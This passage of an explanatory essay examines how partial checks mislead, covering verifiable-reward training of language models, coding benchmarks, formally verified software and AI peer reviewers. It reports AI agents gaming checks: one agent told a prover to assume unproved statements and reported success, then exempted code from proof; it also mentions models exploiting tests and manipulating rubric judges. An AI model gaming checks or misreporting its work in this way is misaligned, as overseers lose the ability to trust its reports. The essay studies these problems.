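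A better detector does not solve this problem. If the check flagged all 50 errors in the half it tests, the average error rate for unflagged statements would fall to 5.3%, but the unchecked ones would still be wrong 10% of the time. Wider coverage leaves fewer statements unchecked but makes the average more misleading about them. If the check tested 900 of the 1,000 statements, with the original error and detection rates, only 2.1% of unflagged statements would be wrong. The 100 unchecked statements would still be wrong 10% of the time, nearly five times as often as the average would lead a reader to expect.

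The reader therefore needs to know which items were checked, and a general notice may not be enough. Pennycook and colleagues told the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps that an unstamped headline might be unchecked or might have been found true. Afterwards, 38.3% still said that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. Only 6.3% gave the correct answer, that it could be either, but they had to write it in because it was not among the options. In the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps, only 16.0% thought unstamped headlines had been verified.

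The "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked (35.2%, compared with 40.9% when there were no stamps), although those headlines were no more likely to be false than before.

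## Training language models with rewards that check part of the answer

Pilots, radiologists and readers use checks on something that already exists, so a gap in coverage can only affect what they notice. When a company trains a language model on an automatic score, the check changes what the model writes. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, along with anything else that tends to accompany a high score.

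### From a score to a change in the model

Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A verifiable reward is a training score that a program can compute, such as one point for a matching answer or for code that passes its tests. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, contrasts RLVR with supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from a judge trained on people's preferences, often a second model called a reward model.

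When a language model is trained on a mathematics problem, it writes several answers, say 16, choosing its words partly at random so that the answers differ. A program finds the final result in each answer, compares it with the known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

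In a common algorithm called GRPO, the direction and strength of the adjustment depend on

(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. The adjustment applies to the whole text of an answer, although the program checked only the end, so a muddled derivation that arrives at the right number gets the same +1.73 as a clear one.

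The program can also misjudge the part it checks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer matching simple but brittle, because a model may solve a problem and write the result in an unexpected format. To reduce these errors, developers simplify expressions before comparing them or reward the right format. The check then fails less often, but it still covers only the final answer.

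### What the score leaves out

Reasoning is the most obvious thing these rewards leave unchecked. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) points out that a model can earn the reward for a correct final answer even when its reasoning does not support that answer. The score also doesn't measure clarity or cover requirements that nobody wrote into the test. For example, software maintainers reject some code that passes every test.

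These rewards also don't check calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, an answer with a probability p of being right earns p on average. "I don't know" earns 0, so even a wild guess is at least as good. A developer could change this by deducting half a point for wrong answers. A guess would then earn p − (1 − p)/2 on average, which is positive only if p is above one-third.

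The effect of training on a quality the reward doesn't measure depends on how that quality varies with the reward, as in the example of the editor who picked a draft by its spelling.

### How choosing by one quality changes another

Suppose that answers differ in a checked quality A and an unchecked quality B, and that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If A and B are jointly normal with correlation r, we can write

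B = r × A + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is the part of B that has nothing to do with A and also averages 0. Someone now takes n answers and keeps the one with the highest A. Since Z played no part in the choice, it still averages 0 in the chosen answer, and so

average gain in B = r × average gain in A

For n = 16, the best answer is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in A. B rises by 0.53 standard deviations if r is 0.3 and falls by the same amount if r is −0.3. Taking more answers increases both effects, though slowly. The gain in A is 1.03 standard deviations for the best of four, 2.51 for the best of 100 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

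These are averages. At r = 0.3 and n = 16, about 29% of the chosen answers are still worse than average in B.

The normal distribution simplifies the calculation, but the conclusion holds whenever the average of B changes linearly with A. This is always true when A is a pass-or-fail score, because a straight line can always join two points. When a quarter of the answers pass, a passing score is 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, as in the GRPO example. Keeping one passing answer therefore changes B by 1.73 × r on average, about as much as taking the best of 16 in the normal case.

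### Why the correlation may not last

The correlation describes the current mix of answers, and training changes that mix. Suppose that two things raise A. Sound methods (S) also raise B, while shortcuts (T), such as code written to suit the known test cases, lower it. Then A = S + T and B = S − T. If S and T vary independently, the correlation between A and B is

r = (variance of S − variance of T) / (variance of S + variance of T)

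When the variance of S is 65 and that of T is 35, r is 0.3, and choosing by A improves B. But as nearly all answers come to use sound methods, S varies less between them. If its variance drops to 19 while that of T stays at 35, r is −0.3, and choosing by A favours shortcuts even though the check hasn't changed. An improvement in B early in training therefore doesn't guarantee that B will keep improving.

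Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, warn that a partial check accepts more wrong answers as the model learns to satisfy it, so an error rate measured before training may be out of date. Verma describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

In related work in economics, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that rewarding employees for a measured task can draw effort away from unmeasured ones. In a simplified version of their model, an employee divides the day between a task that pays a bonus of b per hour and one that earns no bonus but that they do out of pride in the job. Each extra hour of work, on either task, is more tiring than the last. An employee who does some of both will work on the task without a bonus until the satisfaction from another hour of it falls to b, because after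 that the hour is worth more to them on the bonus task. A larger bonus makes them switch sooner. If the task without a bonus is essential, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

The result assumes that the two tasks compete for the same effort. If work on one makes the other easier, a bonus can improve both.

The comparison is loose because a language model doesn't have a working day to divide. The model's earlier training protects the unmeasured qualities, and so does the penalty in many versions of RLVR for moving too far from the original model.

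### Ecuadorian firms and their costs

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, observed a similar shift in company tax returns and related it to Holmström and Milgrom's work. A firm pays tax on its profit, which is revenue minus costs. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority compared firms' declared revenue with records from their customers, banks and card companies. It then sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms that had declared too little revenue to correct their returns.

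Most firms ignored the notice, and only 10–20% filed a correction. When the notice stated how much revenue the authority knew about, 36% of the firms that amended their returns declared exactly that amount. Firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. When the notice gave no figure, firms added 36 cents per dollar.

But the firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, favouring entries that are hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs". Firms had to give employees 15% of profits and pay 25% tax on the rest, so each added dollar of revenue would have brought in about 21 cents of tax if reported costs had stayed the same. Because they rose, it brought in less than one cent.

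The notices covered past years, so firms could change only what they reported. Some of the added costs may have been real, because Carrillo and colleagues also found signs that firms under-report costs to look small and avoid an audit. They doubted that firms were just correcting careless returns, since the offset was about as large for big discrepancies as for small ones. Checking revenue made the revenue figures more accurate but raised hardly any tax, because the authority could not cheaply check costs.

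The accountants who filled in these forms knew which line the authority could verify. Training can produce a similar pattern without such knowledge, just by reinforcing whatever scored well. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so in practice.

### Unrewarded qualities before and after training

Some qualities that the score doesn't measure have improved a lot. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, using a program that checked only the final answer. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests where another language model judges the responses, the trained model's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. Its score on a set of programming problems rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems contained almost no programming.

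The formula's r was clearly positive. This may be partly because the starting model hadn't been trained as an assistant, so almost any practice in giving complete answers could have helped.

The gain was limited, however. The same model reached 79.4% on Arena-Hard after training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model. A model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many subjects, reached 65.0%. The training questions differed as well as the scoring method, and the questions seem to matter more. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics problems and only replaced the verifier with the reward model, the Arena-Hard result rose by 1.6 points. On questions from a wider range of subjects, the same replacement added 7.8 points. Judging style or helpfulness better makes little difference when every prompt is a competition problem.

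The results for written reasoning are more mixed. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They tested whether the model used its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and measuring how much the probability of the final answer changed. They also tested whether the reasoning was complete enough to follow by removing the answer from it and giving the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the second model reached the same answer both times, the reasoning was sufficient by itself.

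After training, the first measure had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer without written reasoning did about as well. The written steps on those tasks had little to do with how the model reached its answer, so a reader who followed them to check the answer would not have been checking the model's actual reasoning.

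Yu and colleagues then added one of the two measures to the training score. That measure improved, the other usually did too, and accuracy stayed about the same. On these tasks, reasoning could therefore improve without lowering accuracy, but the original score did not reward better reasoning.

Calibration has improved in some cases and worsened in others. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave factual questions to families of related models and compared how many each model left unanswered. They measured accuracy and calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) on the questions that every model in a family had attempted.

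| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary assistant | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Same size, after imitating a reasoning model | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Same size, reasoning model trained with RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary assistant | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning model trained with RL | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

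The 14B reasoning model attempted 1,033 more questions than the ordinary assistant. If about 10% of those extra answers were right, it gave roughly 930 wrong answers instead of saying it didn't know. But the model trained only to imitate another model's reasoning did almost the same, so the table is little evidence that the verifiable reward caused this. With the much larger DeepSeek models, accuracy and calibration both improved.

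In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that RLVR makes models far too confident in wrong answers, and they blame the reward. Their mathematical analysis finds that raising accuracy conflicts with reducing calibration error when a single objective has to do both. They trained accuracy and calibration separately, which matched GRPO's accuracy and gave the best calibration of the methods they compared. The DeepSeek result suggests that the harm isn't inevitable, at least in a large model trained for longer.

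Results on instruction following are also mixed. According to Tu and colleagues, several studies found that models followed instructions less faithfully after training that encouraged long reasoning. Others found that models overfit to the few kinds of instruction a program can check, such as a required format. But when researchers used RLVR to train instruction following directly, models improved on a benchmark of 58 unfamiliar constraints.

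### When only a failure tells you much

Many checks are far more reliable when they reject something than when they accept it. A program that fails a valid test has a bug, but one that passes may still have bugs the test doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability and measured it before training two small Qwen models.

| Benchmark and check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the check rejected |
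|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic puzzles, format and range rules | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench mathematics, the model itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

In the second row, the tests rejected nearly 88% of wrong programs, yet almost two-thirds of the programs that passed were wrong, because the problems were so hard that most programs failed to solve them. These figures imply that about 938 of every 1,000 programs were wrong. The tests would reject about 825 of those and pass the other 113, along with only 62 correct programs. GRPO would then reward all 175 equally.

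Xu and colleagues propose an alternative, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), which trains the model only on the rejected answers. It penalizes them to make them less likely and treats the accepted ones as unknown. Lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others, and a rejection doesn't show which others would be better. NOPO therefore limits the penalty in two ways. The penalty on a rejected answer weakens once that answer is clearly less likely than it was in the original model. The penalty is also proportional to the share of the 16 answers that the check accepted, so if the check rejects all 16, the model learns nothing from that problem.

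Across five benchmarks, the smaller model solved an average of 46.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. The larger model's averages were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. NOPO scored highest in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was the larger model on OlympiadBench, where the check rejected only 9% of wrong answers and so gave NOPO little to learn from.

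The ranking depends on how many attempts the model gets. On CodeContests, the smaller model solved these shares of the problems:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After GRPO | After NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO did much better than NOPO when the model had a single attempt. Rewarding programs that passed the partial tests made the model more likely to write a correct one, even though wrong programs earned the same reward. NOPO kept a wider variety of answers, so a large batch was more likely to include a correct program. But someone still has to identify that program, which is difficult without a complete check. GRPO looks like the better choice on these figures for a user who takes the first answer. NOPO suits a setting where a slower, more thorough test can sort through the candidates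 afterwards.

GRPO's improvement also transferred less well to other benchmarks than NOPO's. Before training, the smaller model averaged 23.7% on three other programming benchmarks. After training on CodeContests, it averaged 23.3% with GRPO and 29.5% with NOPO (both with 16 attempts).

### Rubrics as a way to check more

For the many tasks that have no reference answer, developers have begun to use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a model's answer. A rubric for medical advice might include mentioning the main warning signs, avoiding a dangerous drug combination and telling the patient when to see a doctor. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and a weighted sum of its verdicts becomes the reward. Gunjal and colleagues presented an early version, *Rubrics as Rewards*, at a 2026 machine-learning conference, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) builds on this work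 for tasks that no program can verify.

A rubric increases coverage because the check now looks for errors such as an omitted warning sign. But the judge that applies the rubric makes mistakes. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that small changes in how such judges are set up can shift results by as much as the improvements researchers report, and that models can manipulate the judges. The check therefore still misses some of the errors that the rubric newly covers.

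Even a poor judge can help protect a quality that no automatic check covers. In the earlier case with r = −0.3, choosing the best of 16 by A lowers B by 0.53. If a judge's estimates of B have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, and its errors are unrelated to A, then choosing by a score that gives equal weight to A and the judge's estimate raises B by about 0.41. A then rises by 1.13 instead of 1.77. This calculation assumes that the judge stays equally accurate during training, although models can learn to exploit its errors just as they exploit gaps in a test. A third quality missing from the rubric would still be unchecked, as B was before the judge was added.

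### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

If models learn best where a program can score them, their abilities should become uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note rapid progress where success is easy to verify. For open-ended tasks, they cite their own evaluation, in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

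Some evidence from the evaluation organisation METR supports them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the new AI evaluations they asked models to design useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast task length was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times the length observed at Google, and the difference at OpenAI grew between June and October. But plenty of real work is checkable code, so the gap between benchmarks and real work isn't quite the same as the gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks.

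However, progress on checkable tasks can carry over to open-ended ones. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training a small model on mathematics more than doubled its win rate on open-ended requests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If so, a change in the gap will also be harder to detect.

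Yin and colleagues' result suggests that training on checkable tasks also improves open-ended ability, which is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' claim that open-ended ability improves more slowly. If the length of checkable task that models can handle doubled every four months and the length of open-ended task doubled every eight, a year would multiply the first by eight and the second by 2.8, so the gap would widen even though both had improved a great deal. Rejected papers and useless evaluations show that a gap exists at one date. To show that it is growing, researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tests on successive models with equally strict judges, which Kapoor and colleagues say they plan to do.

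## Code that passes its tests and code that is proved correct

Programmers have unusually good automatic checks. A test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. For some programs, a computer can also check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification on every input. Both checks are partial. Few projects write down what their tests leave out, but a proof comes with an exact statement of what it covers, so researchers can see whether the remaining errors are in the part it covers.

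### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. The changed code must pass tests that the old code failed. It must also pass tests that the old code passed, which are meant to catch damage elsewhere.

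In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the change. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 written by people, without telling them which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. Much of the disagreement seems to have been over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

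METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Changes that failed the tests counted as rejected. The adjusted rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it.

These two gaps determine both averages. If G is the test score and M is the unadjusted acceptance rate, then G − M = 34.9 and G − M/0.68 = 24.2, so M is about 23% and G is about 58%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly two in five of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with two in three of the human ones.

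The baseline is the least certain part of the calculation. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also treats every acceptance as correct. If maintainers sometimes accept poor changes, the adjustment overstates how well the models did.

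Maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for not properly fixing the problem. The tests weren't meant to detect verbose code or a disregard for the project's conventions, so they don't cover these errors. They were meant to catch changes that break other code or leave the problem unfixed, so when such a change passes, the tests have usually missed an error. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Companies train models on test results, which could produce this pattern, but the study wasn't designed to find its cause.

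METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally revises a change after review. Better instructions might remove many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic style checks and tests. The study is strong evidence that the gap exists, but its evidence that the gap was growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

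The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. One participant in *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum discussion of the study, objected that the study left out a noticeable jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A more recent result is available, though it comes from a company blog. Hyrax (2026) reports on FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects wrote its criteria for an acceptable change. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset of tasks. This score can't be compared directly with METR's figures, because the tasks in that subset were difficult and METR's changes were mostly small. It suggests that the maintainers' standard was still hard to meet in mid-2026, at least on difficult work.

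### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description didn't specify.

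In one case, the description asks that a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails at the import, before the tests check its behavior.

These results can be reconciled with METR's. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and when it checked 27 problems, it found only one where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model struggled with. The 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the full benchmark, although there may be others among the problems it didn't audit. METR's sample was small and not random, and finding one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Its maintainers could also turn down a working solution because of its style.

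Tests that require a detail missing from the problem statement favour models that have already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an unmentioned parameter, "edit_only", and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced it. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some original solutions or problem details from memory.

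OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check too little and pass incomplete solutions. Engineers named checking too little as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and a review by AI agents found it in 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those percentage points must have come from broken tasks.

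AI agents also write tests for their own changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) took agents' changes that were meant to make software faster and ran the accompanying tests on the old code. In 17 of 28 cases the tests passed there too, so passing them was no evidence of improvement. Of 30 merged changes that the researchers measured, nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

### Twice as many changes and no more reverts

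If tests let many defects through, those defects should cause trouble later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though the paper's main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, a factor of 1.46. Yet the share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

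Over the same period, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The revert figures are reassuring about sudden, serious breakage, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. They are much less informative about other defects, because a revert happens only if someone notices the defect, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Roughly,

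revert rate = share of changes with a defect × share of those someone notices × share of those someone undoes

Suppose that 10% of changes have a defect, and that developers notice 30% of these and revert half of those they notice. The revert rate is then 1.5%. If defects rise to 15% of changes and developers notice only 20% of them, the revert rate is still 1.5%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed defect rises from 7% to 12%.

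Code review has thinned at more than one company, which could plausibly reduce the share of defects that people notice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes made with AI and to 46% on other changes. But He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were singling out AI-written changes for less attention. Among changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

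Developers can also repair a defect without undoing the change that caused it. At He and colleagues' company, bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, while all changes grew by a factor of 1.8. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old or new defects. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is evidence against a large increase in new defects. However, the data didn't show whether a fix touched the same files as the AI-written change.

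In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later changes that repaired a specific earlier one within 30 days, in open-source projects during the first half of 2025. Such a repair followed 3.7% of agents' merged changes and 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents made most of the repairs to their own work. A count of reverts would miss these repairs. However, the difference in defects may be smaller than the ratio suggests if agents' users simply fix things sooner.

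Neither measure is good evidence of code quality, one of the main reasons METR's maintainers gave for rejecting changes. Developers rarely undo a working function just because it is hard to read. The poor readability causes problems months later, when somebody needs to modify the function.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification replaces a sample of inputs with all of them. The programmer writes a specification, which typically has a precondition P that describes the permitted inputs and a postcondition Q that describes an acceptable result. For a program f, the prover then establishes that

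for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, f(x)) is true

For a function that sorts numbers, Q might require each number in the result to be at least as large as the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so a prover would accept it. To rule that function out, Q must also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input. Even then, the proof doesn't cover speed or memory use, because they aren't part of Q.

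The guarantee also depends on parts that the proof assumes are correct, known as the trusted computing base. These include the specification, the prover, the software libraries, the operating system and the hardware. An error is covered if it makes the proved code depart from its specification. A mistake in the specification, or in unproved code that supplies the program with data, is uncovered. If the prover accepts a false proof, the check itself has failed.

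### Bugs in verified software

CompCert is a compiler that translates code written in the language C into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of the code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that had only one correct meaning. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

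"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. In CompCert, a partly verified compiler, the testing found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in an early stage that the developers hadn't verified. One made a comparison between −1 and a value of 0 or 1 false when it should have been true. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's description of the processor did not limit the size of a certain number, so CompCert could generate an instruction that the processor had no room to represent. The developers had expected the program that processes CompCert's output to catch such values, and it did.

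Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there. This is good evidence for the proof, because Csmith concentrated on those stages. The search was incomplete because Csmith didn't generate programs with some common features, such as floating-point numbers and recursion. After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the early stage. A later review, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), also found no problems in the verified parts. Most of the known bugs were in the last step, which writes out the processor instructions.

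In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, disrupting network and file operations, and checking whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
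|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a client's whole request would arrive at once, and crashed when it came in pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

None of the bugs the researchers found in more than eight months of searching was in the protocols that coordinate the servers, even though such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. They found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four ordinary distributed systems, but the comparison is rough because those systems were larger and had far more users.

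To demonstrate the missing requirement in the table, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. The program's developers didn't consider this a bug, because their definition of consistency had never included the requirement. Their proof was sound whether or not this was a bug. But after such a change, someone who had built a payment service on the system, expecting each request to take effect only once, could have charged customers twice.

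The crashed prover is a different kind of problem. The build tool read only the first line of the output, which showed no errors, and missed the later line about the crash. It then accepted any program, including self-contradictory ones. The user could not tell this from a real success, as with a bank's false match between a name and an account number.

The boundary between proved and unproved parts was explicit, so Fonseca and colleagues knew where to test. The bugs were in the specifications, the connecting code and the auxiliary tools, typically a few hundred lines in all. The researchers' tests of these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs without retesting the proved code. Neither this study nor Yang's shows whether developers had examined the unproved parts less carefully because of the proof. Finding out would require a comparison with similar software developed without a proof.

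### When AI writes the proof and the specification

Experts developed CompCert's specification over many years. An AI system can now write the program, the specification and the proof together, and it is easier to prove that a program meets a weaker specification.

A verifier can accept a program after proving very little about it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced another team's method, in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of simple programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had proved, for example, that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right. Another 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification, and the remaining 3.4% had a postcondition of their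 own, which might have been good. The other team had relied on tests for correctness, so many of the programs may have worked, but the acceptance rate didn't measure whether they did.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to have a postcondition tied to a specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% failed on another. Most likely, the AI-written specifications didn't fully capture the task, although some of the tests may have been wrong, as some were in OpenAI's audits.

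People also write bad specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with specifications written by people. They found errors in 80 of the problems, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. An earlier automated search had flagged only 18 problems. Many of the faulty specifications were too permissive.

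AI agents found these errors while trying to prove that their own specifications, written from the problem descriptions, were equivalent to the human ones. When no proof was possible, the agent had to explain why, and often the human specification was at fault. Comparing two independently written specifications is therefore a useful way to check that a specification is correct, which a proof about the code assumes. The comparison misses an error when both specifications misread the description in the same way, and it can raise a false alarm when the description is ambiguous, as it was for 13 problems.

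In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports on a larger project in which AI agents wrote security software and its proofs under human supervision. The prover confirmed all 49,280 required statements. For most components, however, these statements covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside a block of memory, and not whether the component computed the right result.

An agent that couldn't prove some statements told the prover to assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid this. The agent then began marking sections of code as exempt from proof. Banning these exemptions automatically wasn't practical because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs them. The agent raised its success rate by reducing what the prover examined, which is a selection effect within the check.

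Two serious defects survived the completed proofs. In an encryption component, the agent wrote a routine that was correct only for the smallest of several settings. It passed the standard test cases for that setting but failed the cases for larger ones. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula that produces the encryption keys. When Philipp's team tried the program with OpenSSH, a widely used program for the same purpose, the opening exchange worked because it didn't depend on the order of those fields, but the first encrypted message failed. Tests written by the same agent might have missed the error, since an agent that misreads a standard can make the same mistake in both the code and its tests. OpenSSH's developers had written their program independently, so it didn't contain the agent's mistake.

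## AI reviewers: which errors they find and how others respond

A language model that reviews code or a paper can comment on anything, whereas a test or a proof detects only errors that someone specified in advance. The model's makers intend it to cover almost every kind of error, so nearly all its misses count as failures of the check rather than gaps in its coverage. But it finds some kinds of error far more often than others, and nobody has written down which, so in practice its users face the same problem as users of a partial check.

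### Errors planted in scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. Numerical errors included swapped digits, and mathematical errors included flipped signs. Citation errors misreported another paper's findings. General errors included contradictions between the abstract and the main text. The table shows the share of errors that three of the best systems found.

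| Papers and system | Numerical | Mathematical | General | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 80% | 76% | 73% | 18% |
| Astrophysics, Claude Code | 91% | 71% | 56% | 27% |
| Astrophysics, Skepthical | 80% | 74% | 82% | 47% |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 91% | 91% | 84% | 58% |
| Machine learning, Claude Code | 87% | 71% | 76% | 60% |
| Machine learning, Skepthical | 91% | 78% | 84% | 53% |

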